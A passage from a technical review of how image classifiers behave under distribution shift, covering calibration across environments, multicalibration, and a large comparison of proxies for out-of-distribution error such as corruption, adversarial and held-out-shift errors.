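Averaging helps when a shift makes the networks disagree. Suppose three of five networks are 95% sure that a blurred animal is a cow, and the other two are 95% sure it is a camel. The average probability of a cow is 59%, much lower than any single network's confidence. But copies of B never disagree, so an ensemble of them would still be 92% confident in the swapped future. The results on corrupted images therefore support using ensembles for shifts that make networks disagree, but they are weak evidence about spurious features that all the networks share.

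In these experiments, calibration on ID data did not reliably predict calibration under shift. On handwritten digits, one method that learns a distribution over the weights had the lowest ID accuracy but by far the best Brier score once the digits were strongly rotated or moved. On the larger datasets, ensembles did best instead. Ovadia and colleagues also simulated a shift in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements by randomly replacing the values of categorical features. Temperature scaling fitted to the original data then gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

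In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) kept a network fixed while testing it on 15 types of image corruption, one after another. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fluctuated widely. ECE was about 20% on both the first and the last thousand images, but the gaps between confidence and accuracy followed very different patterns, so the same correction would not have suited both.

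They also tested test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps adjusting itself to unlabelled images while in use. Many such methods train the network to make its own predictions more certain. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, one of them tripled the calibration error because the network's confidence rose more than its accuracy. An adaptation method that improves accuracy on corrupted images can therefore make the network's confidence less reliable.

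Their own method perturbs the average and spread of the signals in an early layer, which mostly carry visual style. The confidence is the share of perturbations that leave the answer unchanged, with a correction for networks that rely on style. They report that this reduces calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points compared with conventional methods. The method assumes that the network bases its answers on content, but content may include the background of a photograph. A network that relies on backgrounds could then give the same wrong answer every time and receive high confidence for it.

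*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) finds that adversarially trained networks tend to be less overconfident, and that engineers can use the networks' confidence to reject wrong answers on both clean and attacked images. But lower overconfidence doesn't guarantee a lower ECE. An underconfident network that is right 84% of the time with an average confidence of 74% has an ECE of at least 0.10, while an overconfident one that is right 95% of the time with 99% confidence on every answer has an ECE of only 0.04. The paper also reports that robust networks seem to overfit to the attacks used in training.

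### Calibration in every environment

In the cow and camel example, checking calibration separately in each collection reveals B's miscalibration before any shift occurs. B's confidence of 92% is seven points too low in collection 1 and seven points too high in collection 2. These errors cancel in the pooled data, where its confidence is exactly right. S is calibrated in both collections, so the pooled check can't distinguish it from B.

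Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose using calibration across domains as a proxy for OOD performance. They give the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the features behind the prediction relate differently to illness in the two hospitals, and the classifier may rely on something unstable, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. A rate of 90% in both hospitals is a sign of robustness.

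A lemma ties the check to invariance, the condition that the same output goes with the same label frequencies in every environment. For a classifier f that outputs the probability of the positive class, it has two parts:

1. If f is calibrated in every training environment, it is invariant across them.
2. If f is invariant across them, some function g turns its outputs into probabilities that are calibrated in all of them, without raising the mean squared error in any.

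The first part follows from the definitions. For the second, let g replace each output with the observed frequency of positive labels among inputs with that output. Invariance makes this frequency the same in every environment, so the same g works in all of them. For example, if S gave every answer a confidence of 70%, it would be invariant but badly calibrated, and g would change 70% to 85%. No single g works for B, because its confidence would have to be 99% in one collection and 85% in the other.

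The lemma covers only the environments in the training data (and mixtures of them). To say something about new ones, Wald and colleagues assume a linear classifier whose features follow bell curves. The stable features have the same distribution for each class everywhere. The averages and variances of the spurious features change between environments. With d spurious features and k training environments, their theorem reads:

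If there are k > 2d environments and they differ in a sufficiently general way, every linear classifier calibrated in all of them gives each spurious feature zero weight.

Such a classifier is then also calibrated in every new environment of this kind. The proof starts from a condition that calibration imposes. Let w be the classifier's weights, μᵢ the average features of the positive class in environment i (the negative class has the opposite average), and Σᵢ their covariance, which describes their spread. Then the ratio

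(w · μᵢ) / (w · Σᵢw)

must be the same in every environment. The numerator measures how far apart the classifier puts the two classes, and the denominator how much its scores vary within a class.

An example with a single spurious feature shows why two training environments are too few. Suppose the feature's average for cows is 1 with a variance of 1 in the first environment, and 2 with a variance of 2 in the second, while camels have the opposite averages. A classifier that uses only this feature can be calibrated in both environments, because the ratio of average to variance is 1 in each. When the feature is 1, for example, the probability of a cow is 88% in both. The classifier is right 84% of the time in the first environment and 92% in the second, but its accuracy falls to 16% in a new environment where the average for cows is −1 and the variance is 1. A third training environment with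 an average of 1 and a variance of 2 would have exposed the problem, because the probability of a cow when the feature is 1 would be 73% there instead of 88%.

If the spurious features are independent and equally variable within each environment, d + 2 suitably different environments are enough. This is one more than IRM needs in the similar setting of Rosenfeld and colleagues. A second theorem covers linear regression on the outcome's causes and its spurious effects. With c causes, it requires more than max(c + 2, d) environments, again under conditions on how they differ.

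### Three ways to use it

Wald and colleagues turn the proxy into a rule for choosing models, a correction for trained models and a training method.

Calibration can be used to select a model by recalibrating every candidate, discarding those whose in-distribution accuracy is below a chosen threshold, and picking the one with the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) over the training environments. Without recalibration, an invariant model could be rejected simply because it is overconfident.

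**Robust calibration.** Isotonic regression adjusts a model's probabilities with a function that never reverses their order. The usual version fits this function to the pooled data, while the robust version minimises the largest mean squared error in any one environment. For B, the pooled version gives a confidence of 92% and the robust version gives 85%, which matches B's accuracy in collection 2 but is 14 points too low in collection 1. Neither version changes B's answers.

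**Training with a penalty.** Calibration Loss Over Environments, or CLOvE, adds a calibration penalty for each environment to the ordinary training loss. For m examples, the penalty is

(1/m²) · the sum, over all pairs i and j, of (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) · k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the confidence, cᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k is larger the closer the two confidences are. If a model is overconfident at some level of confidence, the errors there mostly have the same sign, and their products add up. If it is calibrated, they cancel. With unlimited data, the penalty is zero only for a calibrated classifier.

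The researchers tested the last two methods on four datasets from WILDS, a collection of natural shifts. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs, on three of them for networks that began with ordinary training (ERM). CivilComments groups online comments by the demographic identities they mention, and the network classifies each comment as toxic or harmless.

| Dataset | Score | Original | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
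|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Worst region, later years | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| CivilComments | Average over groups | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

The gain on FMoW is far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was less than two points. On Camelyon17, the original networks had a standard deviation of 14.4 points, so with four runs a nine-point difference could be due to chance. Calibration also reduced this standard deviation, to 4.9 points with CLOvE. On the fourth dataset, where the task is to predict an area's wealth from a satellite image, robust calibration raised the correlation between predicted and true wealth only from 0.832 to 0.834.

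It is less clear that these gains come from dropping spurious features. Isotonic regression keeps the order of the predictions, so with two classes it can change accuracy only by moving the cut-off between the two answers. On CivilComments, the pooled version alone gives 13 of the 17 points that CLOvE gains, so a better cut-off can produce most of the improvement there without changing how the network uses its features. CLOvE also retrains the top layers on validation data that the original network did not train on. The comparison doesn't include a network given the same extra training without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

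The evidence for using calibration to select models comes from Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label well in training and badly in the test environment. Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks with each of three methods: ERM, IRM and CLOvE. Average ECE over the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with OOD accuracy, so networks with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate in the test environment. The penalty of IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, had a correlation of −0.59 with OOD accuracy.

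The network with the best ID accuracy scored 85.4% in the training environments and 11.0% in the test environment. When the researchers instead chose the network with the lowest average ECE among those above an ID accuracy threshold, OOD accuracy was 65.0% with the threshold just below 75% and dropped sharply with the threshold above 75%. They knew where to set the threshold because the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time by design. An engineer with real data doesn't know how accurate the best invariant model is, so the threshold is as hard to choose as the penalty weight in IRM.

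Average ECE avoids one failure of IRMv1. Kamath and colleagues showed that, when the digits are reliable, a predictor that depends on colour can satisfy the IRMv1 penalty because two errors in its confidence cancel. Average ECE measures calibration separately at each confidence level, so it penalises this predictor. In the simplified version with two binary features, the CLOvE objective finds the right predictor.

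The result was weaker in actual networks. When the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time, the networks' mistakes in reading digits were about as large as the effect CLOvE had to detect, and CLOvE had difficulty finding the invariant solution. It came close when the digit and colour swapped roles, making colour the stable feature. Even with the digit as the stable feature, choosing networks by average ECE still worked better than choosing by the IRMv1 penalty.

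### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem requires more environments than most datasets have. Camelyon17 has four training hospitals, so even if a linear model described it, the theorem would cover only one spurious feature. With the five regions of FMoW, it would cover two. Tissue images from different hospitals probably differ in far more ways, such as staining, scanners and patients. With too few environments, a classifier can be calibrated in all of them by coincidence, as in the cow example.

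Deep networks violate the linearity assumption. Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear predictor, which fails only far from the training data, would also pass a calibration check, because its confidence in the training environments would be almost exactly right. Wald and colleagues therefore regard their theorems as motivation for the method, not as a full justification.

The theorems also assume unlimited data, and splitting a dataset by environment leaves even less data for each estimate. With 500 validation images per hospital and ten bins, many bins would hold fewer than 50 images, and a well-calibrated network could have an ECE of several percentage points in each hospital by chance.

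Calibration checks also depend on the less obvious assumption that the environment has no direct effect on the label. Suppose a test gives the right result for 85% of sick patients and 85% of healthy ones in every hospital. Where half the patients are sick, 85% of those with a positive result are sick. Where a tenth are sick, only 39% are. The test works the same way in both hospitals, but no single probability assigned to a positive result can be calibrated in both. Unless the classifier also has information that explains the different rates of illness, a calibration check would count this stable test as spurious.

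### Multicalibration

Checking calibration by environment requires a list of environments. Multicalibration, an idea from fairness research, checks it for many overlapping groups instead. Let Y be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let f(X) be the predicted probability of a cow. A function h assigns a weight to each photograph, for example 1 to members of a group and 0 to everyone else. The classifier is multicalibrated for a collection of such functions if, for each of them,

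the expected value of h(X) · (Y − f(X)) is zero among inputs with the same f(X).

We can also use weights to imitate a distribution shift. If foggy photographs will be twice as common in future, we can give each of them twice the weight now. This works as long as each input keeps the same label. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove that, under this condition, a predictor multicalibrated over a rich enough collection of weights is close to the best possible one on every shifted distribution the weights cover.

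When the relation between input and label changes, weights on inputs alone are no longer enough. Suppose we know only the background of each photograph. Half the backgrounds are green in both collections, so a weight based on the background is 1 for every photograph and reveals nothing about B. Wu and colleagues therefore let the weight depend on the label as well:

h(x, y) = (how common x with label y is in the target) / (how common it is in the source)

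With the pooled data as the source and collection 1 as the target, a cow on grass gets a weight of 0.99/0.92, or 1.08, and a camel on grass gets 0.01/0.08, or 0.125. Among green photographs, 92% of which show cows, B's weighted error is

0.92 × 1.08 × (1 − 0.92) + 0.08 × 0.125 × (0 − 0.92) = 0.07,

which is exactly how far B's confidence is off in collection 1. For S, the weighted error is zero.

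Wu and colleagues prove that, if the collection contains these weights for every environment, multicalibration on the pooled data is equivalent to invariance across the environments. This extends the lemma of Wald and colleagues in two ways. First, the result also holds approximately, which is useful because no trained network is perfectly calibrated. If the weighted squared calibration error is at most α, adjusting the predictor's outputs cannot lower its mean squared error in any environment by more than 2√α, which is 0.02 for α = 0.0001. Second, the result applies to any set of target distributions, including ones from which nobody has collected data.

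The second extension makes choosing the weights the hard part. To include the swapped future, an engineer would have to give camels on grass a weight of 0.90/0.08, or about 11, and would need a reason to expect so many of them. Adding every conceivable weight would not work, because each one excludes more predictors. If the collection contains the weight h(x, y) = y, only a predictor that gets every label exactly right can pass, which is impossible when labels are noisy. A collection with weights for both the swapped future and the blur future would exclude B and S, but it would still admit a predictor that gives every photograph a 50% chance of showing a cow.

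## Testing all the measures on the same 31,000 models

Researchers have mostly tested corruption, adversarial, invariance and calibration measures on different networks and different data, so when two studies disagree about a measure, the cause may be the choice of networks or test sets. Wenzel and colleagues calculated all these measures for the same networks on the same data to find out how well each one predicts error under natural shifts, and how much it improves on predictions from ID error alone.

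### The networks and the data

Wenzel and colleagues started every network from published weights trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset. Test images from that dataset count as ID, and images of the same classes from another source count as OOD. Taori and colleagues had instead studied shifts away from ImageNet itself.

The nine architectures are convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 and EfficientNetV2), transformers (ViT, DeiT and Swin) and networks that use simpler layers to combine information from different parts of the image (MLP-Mixer, ResMLP and gMLP). The datasets form ten tasks. The table lists each task with the average percentage error of DeiT, which had the lowest OOD error overall.

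| Task | What differs between datasets | ID–OOD pairs | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style, such as photograph or sketch | 12 | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 12 | 11.8 | 32.8 |
| DomainNet | Style, such as clip art or infographic | 30 | 31.6 | 70.3 |
| Office-Home | Style | 12 | 13.1 | 34.1 |
| SVIRO | Car model, in rendered images of rear seats | 90 | 1.4 | 21.9 |
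| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 12 | 12.7 | 66.1 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| FMoW | Year of the satellite image | 1 | 46.8 | 54.3 |
| iWildCam | Camera site | 1 | 27.5 | 28.9 |
| RxRx1 | Experiment, in microscope images of cells | 1 | 92.5 | 93.9 |

In the first six tasks, the researchers fine-tuned on each dataset in turn and tested on all the others. The ten car models in SVIRO therefore give 10 × 9 = 90 pairs, more than half of the 172.

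For each architecture and training dataset, they tried two learning rates, trained for 10 or 100 passes through the data, and fine-tuned either the whole network or only its last layer. They trained each combination with AugMix, with RandAugment (which applies random image operations) and with no extra augmentation. This gives 216 networks per training dataset, or 7,776 over the 36 datasets. They also trained with only 100 or 10 images per class. With these runs included, the settings in the appendix give 23,328 networks, so the reported total of over 31,000 presumably includes runs not listed there.

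They calculated six measures for each network on both ID and OOD images: error, log loss, ECE in ten bins, demographic disparity between two inferred groups, and adversarial error at two attack sizes. They also corrupted the ID test images in 17 ways at five strengths and calculated every measure except adversarial error on the corrupted images.

### How to score a proxy

For a single ID–OOD pair, the score of a measure is its rank correlation with OOD error across the networks. A positive score means that networks that do better on the measure tend to have lower OOD error. Wenzel and colleagues average these scores within each task and then across tasks:

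average score = the mean, over tasks, of the mean rank correlation over the task's ID–OOD pairs

They do not put the networks from all datasets into one plot, because differences between datasets could create a trend that exists in none of them. Suppose three networks have ID accuracies of 90%, 92% and 94% on an easy dataset and OOD accuracies of 80%, 78% and 76%. On a hard dataset, three networks have ID accuracies of 50%, 52% and 54% and OOD accuracies of 40%, 38% and 36%. The rank correlation is −1 within each dataset, but +0.54 over all six networks because one dataset is easier.

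Averaging has its own drawbacks. An average of 0.5 could mean a correlation of 0.5 in every task, or a perfect correlation in half the tasks and none in the rest. Weighting tasks equally also gives the single FMoW pair as much influence as all 90 SVIRO pairs combined. Wenzel and colleagues note that the average is not a correlation in the statistical sense, though they consider it a meaningful measure of how predictive a proxy is.

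A high score may also be redundant, because a measure can predict OOD error merely by repeating ID error. The researchers therefore calculate an adjusted score, which uses much the same idea as effective robustness:

1. For each ID–OOD pair, fit a straight line that predicts OOD error from ID error.
2. Subtract the prediction from each network's actual OOD error.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the measure and these remainders.
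4. Average over pairs and tasks as before.

The invented example below has four networks, with errors in per cent. The fitted line is OOD error = ID error + 20.

| ID error | OOD error | Remainder | Error on corrupted images | Error on another natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | +2 | 25 | 42 |
| 20 | 38 | −2 | 35 | 40 |
| 30 | 48 | −2 | 45 | 50 |
| 40 | 62 | +2 | 55 | 66 |

Error on corrupted images ranks the networks exactly as OOD error does, so its ordinary score is 1. But ID error also gives that ranking, so the adjusted score for corruption error is 0. Error on the other natural shift swaps two networks, which lowers its ordinary score to 0.8. Its adjusted score is higher, at 0.45, because it helps show which networks do worse than their ID error suggests.

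### What each measure adds to ID error

ID error was the best predictor of OOD error among the measures that need only ID data, with an average score of 0.49. Error on corrupted images came close, at 0.44, but its adjusted score was 0.01. The two are closely related, with an average rank correlation of 0.68. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that the corruption test adds no information about OOD error beyond what ID error already provides.

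This conclusion may be too strong for individual tasks. If a single ID–OOD pair had exactly these three correlations, the standard formula for linear correlations would give an adjusted score of

(0.44 − 0.49 × 0.68) / √(1 − 0.49²) = 0.12.

The reported average can be lower because the correlations vary between tasks and because the method combines a linear fit with rank correlations. An average near zero may include some tasks where corruption scores are useful and others where they are misleading.

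The study's results on augmentation also suggest that corruption scores have some value. With full training datasets, AugMix and RandAugment together lowered error on corrupted images by an average of 6.6 points and error on natural OOD images by 2.0 points. ID error fell by only 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. An engineer who looked only at ID error would see no reason to use augmentation, but corruption error would correctly indicate that it helps. The adjusted score can still be near zero because the networks also differ in architecture, learning rate and training length, which may hide the effect of augmentation.

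Adversarial error and log loss on ID data were weaker predictors than ID error and added little or nothing after adjustment. Adversarial error was closely related to error on corrupted images, so Wenzel and colleagues consider it informative for someone who expects artificial corruptions.

ECE on ID data did not predict OOD error or OOD log loss. It also did worst, and adversarial error best, when the researchers checked how well each measure on ID data predicts the same measure on OOD data. ECE on corrupted images was considerably more informative about OOD calibration than ECE on clean ones, the one exception to their finding that corruption tests add little. An engineer who wants to know whether a network's confidence will remain reliable should therefore also check its calibration on corrupted images.

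Demographic disparity did not predict OOD error either, but it did predict OOD calibration, so it may be useful for deciding how far to trust a network's confidence.

ImageNet error before fine-tuning was among the strongest predictors after adjustment. Errors on shifted versions of ImageNet, such as ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2, added little predictive power because they were almost perfectly correlated with ordinary ImageNet error. However, all networks with the same architecture started from the same weights, so this part of the comparison is based on only nine sets of starting weights.

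### Error on another natural shift

The best predictor of OOD error on a target shift was error on other natural shifts. For a network trained on PACS photographs with sketches as the target, for example, the researchers averaged its error on paintings and cartoons. This held-out error predicted OOD error better than ID error did, and it added significant information after adjustment. Likewise, the best predictor of log loss, ECE, disparity or adversarial error on the target was the same measure on held-out shifts. Wenzel and colleagues recommend that anyone worried about distribution shift prioritize held-out OOD data.

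The four tasks with a single pair have no other shift to hold out, so this result comes from only six tasks. The missing tasks probably don't explain the advantage over ID error, because ID error predicts well in three of them. Part of the advantage may come from using more data, since the held-out error averages over eight other cars for SVIRO and four other styles for DomainNet.

Using held-out shifts still requires assuming that the next shift will resemble the ones already available. Suppose someone has labelled cow and camel photographs from a region where backgrounds agree with the label only 20% of the time. The background classifier B gets 20% of them right and the shape classifier S gets 85%, so an engineer would choose S, which is right if the next shift swaps the backgrounds but wrong if it blurs the images. In the study, the held-out shift and the target shift always belong to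 the same task. Results on the other cars in SVIRO are a natural guide to results on a new car, but they may be a poor guide to results with a dirty camera lens.

### Four underlying factors

Wenzel and colleagues also used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that account for most of the variation in a larger set of measurements. They had up to 16 measurements for each network trained on a full dataset, and approximated each measurement as a weighted sum:

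measurement i ≈ λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + λᵢ₃f₃ + λᵢ₄f₄

The f's are the factors, whose values differ from network to network. The weights λ, called loadings, lie between −1 and 1 and show how closely a measurement follows each factor. The researchers kept four factors because only four accounted for at least as much variation as an average measurement. Factors don't come with names, so researchers interpret each one by which measurements have large loadings on it.

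| Factor | Measurements with large loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Error, log loss and adversarial error on ID images, error and log loss on corrupted images, and to a large extent OOD error and log loss |
| 2 | Almost every OOD measurement, and no others |
| 3 | ECE |
| 4 | Demographic disparity |

Factor 1 is consistent with the finding that ID error, corrupted error and adversarial error contain much the same information. Factor 2 shows that all three leave out part of OOD performance. Corrupted error has a loading close to zero on factor 2, but the loading should be large if artificial corruptions imitated natural shifts well. ECE and disparity each have their own factor, so both are largely independent of how accurate a network is.

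The factor analysis is weaker evidence than the average scores because it pools networks from all datasets. The researchers put all measurements on a common scale but describe no correction for the difficulty of each dataset. DeiT's ID error is 1.4% on SVIRO and 31.6% on DomainNet, and most networks will do worse on DomainNet under every test. Factor 1 may therefore partly reflect dataset difficulty. Factor 2 may partly reflect the severity of the shift, as DeiT loses 53 points on Terra Incognita and one point on iWildCam. The same problem led Wenzel and colleagues to calculate correlations separately for each pair.

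### Four patterns of ID and OOD accuracy

The average score of 0.49 for ID error combines tasks that behave very differently. When the researchers plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for each of the 172 pairs, they found four patterns, and which one a pair showed depended mostly on the task.

| Pattern | What happens | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy | Office-Home, DomainNet, FMoW, iWildCam, RxRx1, some pairs in PACS and VLCS |
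| Vertical line | Networks with nearly equal ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy | SVIRO, Camelyon17, the other pairs in PACS and VLCS |
| Horizontal line | OOD accuracy is very low whatever the ID accuracy | Some pairs in Terra Incognita |
| No trend | ID and OOD accuracy seem unrelated | The other pairs in Terra Incognita |

The division is not exact. The appendix describes a clear relationship for every DomainNet pair, but the main text uses the pair from infographics to quick drawings as its example of a horizontal line.

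The rising lines support the findings of Miller and colleagues, who also saw them on FMoW and iWildCam. The vertical line on Camelyon17 is consistent with the wide spread they found there. Wenzel and colleagues reject the claim that results generally fall on a line.

A vertical line might appear simply because the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. Wenzel and colleagues doubt this because the same architectures should then do best on every OOD dataset, whereas the ranking seems largely random from one dataset pair to the next. Their own averages are more consistent than this suggests. Either DeiT or Swin has the lowest average OOD error in nine of the ten tasks, and ResNet-50 is slightly ahead of DeiT on the tenth, VLCS. On SVIRO, the architectures' average ID and OOD errors have a rank correlation of about 0.85, so easy test data may explain part of the vertical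 pattern there.

Over all pairs, the architectures rank almost the same by average ID error as by average OOD error, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The table shows some of these averages in per cent. SVIRO strongly influences the averages because they appear to weight all 172 pairs equally.

| Architecture | ID error | OOD error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 10.1 | 36.4 | 26.3 |
| Swin | 11.1 | 37.1 | 26.0 |
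| ViT | 12.4 | 38.4 | 25.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4 | 40.6 | 28.3 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.5 | 44.3 | 29.8 |

In-distribution (ID) error predicts very well which architecture does best on average over many datasets, but only moderately well which network does best on one particular shift, which is the choice an engineer usually has to make.

The size of the shift does not seem to determine the pattern. DeiT loses 57% of its ID accuracy on DomainNet, where the lines rise, and 61% on Terra Incognita, where they don't. On SVIRO it loses only 21%, yet the pattern is vertical. These results seem at odds with the order Teney and colleagues suggest, from rising lines under the mildest shifts to horizontal lines under the most extreme ones. But they call that order informal, and it concerns how many features become misleading, which can be measured only indirectly by lost accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues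 also found no clear link between the size of the loss and the predictive value of each measure.

### Measures that help on one task and mislead on another

On Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs, better ID calibration and lower disparity correlated strongly with higher OOD accuracy. On FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, the correlation was strongly negative, so better-calibrated networks tended to do worse. The FMoW result comes from a single ID–OOD pair, so it may not hold for satellite images in general. It does show that the correlation of ECE and disparity with OOD accuracy can reverse between two ordinary datasets.

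Calibration on held-out shifts was just as inconsistent. Better calibration went with higher OOD accuracy on Office-Home but lower OOD accuracy on DomainNet, although both tasks involve changes of style. Wenzel and colleagues present this as evidence against Wald and colleagues' claim that calibration across several environments indicates OOD robustness. But Wald and colleagues propose recalibrating every candidate model before comparing them, and they use calibration in the training environments. Wenzel and colleagues trained each network on only one dataset and describe no recalibration, so a high ECE on held-out data could reflect only ordinary overconfidence.

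Corruption scores were also better predictors for networks trained on artificial images, such as sketches or clip art, and tested on real ones than in the reverse direction. Each direction covers 12 pairs from PACS, DomainNet and Office-Home. This may be because noise and blur give a clean drawing some of the irregular texture of a photograph, while no corruption in the list makes a photograph look like a drawing.

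### Which conclusions survive the study's limits

Wenzel and colleagues name several limits of their study. The published weights came from different pre-training procedures, with different optimisers, augmentations and sometimes different data. ViT, for example, had trained on a larger version of ImageNet than most of the other networks. A difference between two architectures may therefore come from how they were trained, which makes the ranking unreliable as evidence about architecture. This problem affects the results on proxies less, because an engineer who downloads these networks has to choose among them whatever the reason for their differences. Pre-training could still affect which proxies work, and the researchers did not vary it separately.

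They also trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much results vary with the random seed. Random variation in OOD accuracy lowers every measure's correlation with OOD accuracy. This effect should be small for averages over many networks and pairs, and it probably doesn't explain why ID error beats all the other ID measures. It is more likely to distort results from a single pair, such as the reversal on FMoW.

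The invariance score has a more basic problem. Wenzel and colleagues inferred its two groups using the method of Creager and colleagues, but write that they would not expect meaningful groups in data from a single distribution. A score based on such groups is weak evidence of whether a relation holds across real hospitals or camera sites. The study doesn't test invariance across known environments, so its invariance result is only that disparity between inferred groups does not identify networks with high OOD accuracy.

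The paper's adversarial attacks have budgets of only 0.001 and 0.02 in the ℓ2 norm, and it does not discuss the consequences. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, saving a 224 by 224 image with 256 levels per colour changes it by about 0.44 through rounding, which is 22 times the larger budget. Adversarial training for images of this size commonly uses ℓ2 budgets of up to 5. An attack with a budget of 0.02 can change a network's answer only for images that are already very close to its decision boundary, so adversarial error is little more than ordinary error plus a few borderline cases. The researchers also averaged the results for the two attack sizes, which brings adversarial error even closer to ordinary error.

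The adjusted score makes this problem worse because it removes the influence of ID error from OOD error but not from the measure under test. For linear correlations, this multiplies a measure's score by √(1 − r²), where r is the measure's correlation with ID error. If adversarial error had a correlation of 0.99 with ID error, the factor would be 0.14, so its adjusted score could not exceed 0.14 even if the part of adversarial error not explained by ID error perfectly predicted what remained of OOD error. For corrupted error, with a correlation of 0.68, the factor is 0.73, so the shrinkage cannot explain a score as low as 0.01.

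The study shows that very weak attacks add almost nothing to ID error, but not whether stronger attacks would. Taori and colleagues provide better evidence on that, having found almost no link between effective robustness under attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The weakness of the attacks also limits the finding that adversarial error carries over best from ID to OOD data, since much of this may reflect the link between ID and OOD error.

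Another limit the paper does not list is that no network in the study had adversarial training or a training method for invariance. The networks may therefore have differed too little in these properties for the corresponding measures to predict anything. If all the candidates for the cow and camel task were slightly different copies of B, an invariance score could not pick out a robust one, because there would be none. Adding S to the candidates would let the same score identify the robust one in the swapped future. The advice to compare ordinarily fine-tuned networks by ID error still holds, but the study does not show that training for invariance or adversarial robustness is useless.

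### The missing falling line

Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose. They suspect that such trade-offs are uncommon unless someone chooses the test set to produce them, and they advise engineers to focus on reducing ID error. They also speculate that a large pretrained network is unlikely to overfit the fine-tuning data.

Teney and colleagues dispute this advice because they found downward trends hidden within the vertical line on Camelyon17. The larger study used only two training lengths, 10 and 100 passes, so it was unlikely to reveal how the two accuracies change during training.

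On Waterbirds and on WildTime-arXiv, a dataset of research papers from different years, they used ordinary training and well-known variations of it, such as balancing the classes or blending pairs of examples, instead of the diversity penalty from Camelyon17. They repeated every run with ten seeds and recorded ID and OOD accuracy after each pass through the data. The passes with the highest ID accuracy were clearly different from those with the highest OOD accuracy, both within a method and between methods, so ID accuracy was a poor guide to when to stop training and which method to use.

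This disproves any general rule that higher ID accuracy brings higher OOD accuracy, but it does not show that the recommendation fails on average. Teney and colleagues say that the frequency of inverse correlations is hard to estimate. They advise engineers to track several measures, such as accuracy on several distributions, which is close to what Wenzel and colleagues recommend, using held-out shifts. The two groups disagree mainly about what to do when no such data exist. In the larger study, ID error is then the best single measure, but an engineer with reason to expect a misleading background cannot rely on it.

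According to Teney and colleagues, a 2022 study of optimisers by Naganuma and colleagues covered a wider range of training settings than earlier work and found various relations between ID and OOD accuracy, not only a straight line. This supports the view that the relation depends on which networks researchers include.

No independent group appears to have repeated the whole comparison, which took the equivalent of 17 years on a single graphics processor. The code is public as the *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Inspector*, a configurable library that includes more than 40 datasets, adversarial attacks, calibration error and corruptions of both ID and OOD images. A partial repeat could test the study's least secure conclusion without retraining all 31,000 networks, by adding adversarially trained networks and raising the attack budget from 0.02 to between 1 and 5.

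## Whether the disagreement persists in other models and tests

Wenzel and colleagues' study lacked adversarially trained networks and strong attacks. A newer comparison has both. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 published ImageNet classifiers, including adversarially trained ones, and let the attacks change each colour value by up to 8/255. They scored nine qualities of every network, five of which matter most here:

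- **accuracy** on ordinary ImageNet test images;
- **adversarial robustness**, the share of that accuracy left under two attacks, ten-step PGD and a one-step version of it;
- **corruption robustness**, the share left on ImageNet-C;
- **OOD robustness**, the share left on five datasets of renditions, sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes and images with artificial textures;
- **calibration error**, the geometric mean of ECE and a similar error calculated class by class, which gives much smaller values than ECE alone.

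Hesse and colleagues found no significant rank correlation between adversarial robustness and either corruption robustness (p = 0.84) or OOD robustness (p = 0.15). The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two qualities were unrelated. An earlier study had found positive correlations, and Hesse and colleagues also got 0.65 and 0.69 when they used a similar, smaller pool of networks. The sign of the correlation depends on the architecture. Convolutional networks with higher adversarial robustness tended to have lower corruption and OOD robustness, while transformers with higher adversarial robustness tended to have higher. The negative correlation appeared in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet with 1,000 classes, but not in those trained on the version with 21,000.

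Wenzel and colleagues found a separate calibration factor, and the paper likewise reports that calibration error was unrelated to most of the other qualities. It is inconsistent about accuracy, however. One passage reports that more accurate networks had significantly lower calibration error, but another leaves accuracy out of the list of significant correlations. Object focus, which measures how little accuracy falls when an object is placed on a background from another class, was strongly correlated with every quality except calibration error.

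Accuracy and OOD robustness also correlated, but this is hard to interpret because dividing OOD accuracy by ordinary accuracy doesn't remove the influence of ordinary accuracy. On ImageNetV2, for example, more accurate standard networks keep a larger share of their accuracy, so the two scores would correlate even among networks with no effective robustness. All five OOD datasets change the style or texture of the image, so the results may not apply to images from a new hospital or country.

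### What each training choice improves and harms

Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups of networks that differed mainly in how they were trained. The table gives the averages before and after each change, with calibration error multiplied by 1,000. Self-supervised networks first learn from images without labels, and semi-supervised networks learn from both labelled and unlabelled images. A1 is a published training recipe that uses 600 passes through the data and strong augmentation.

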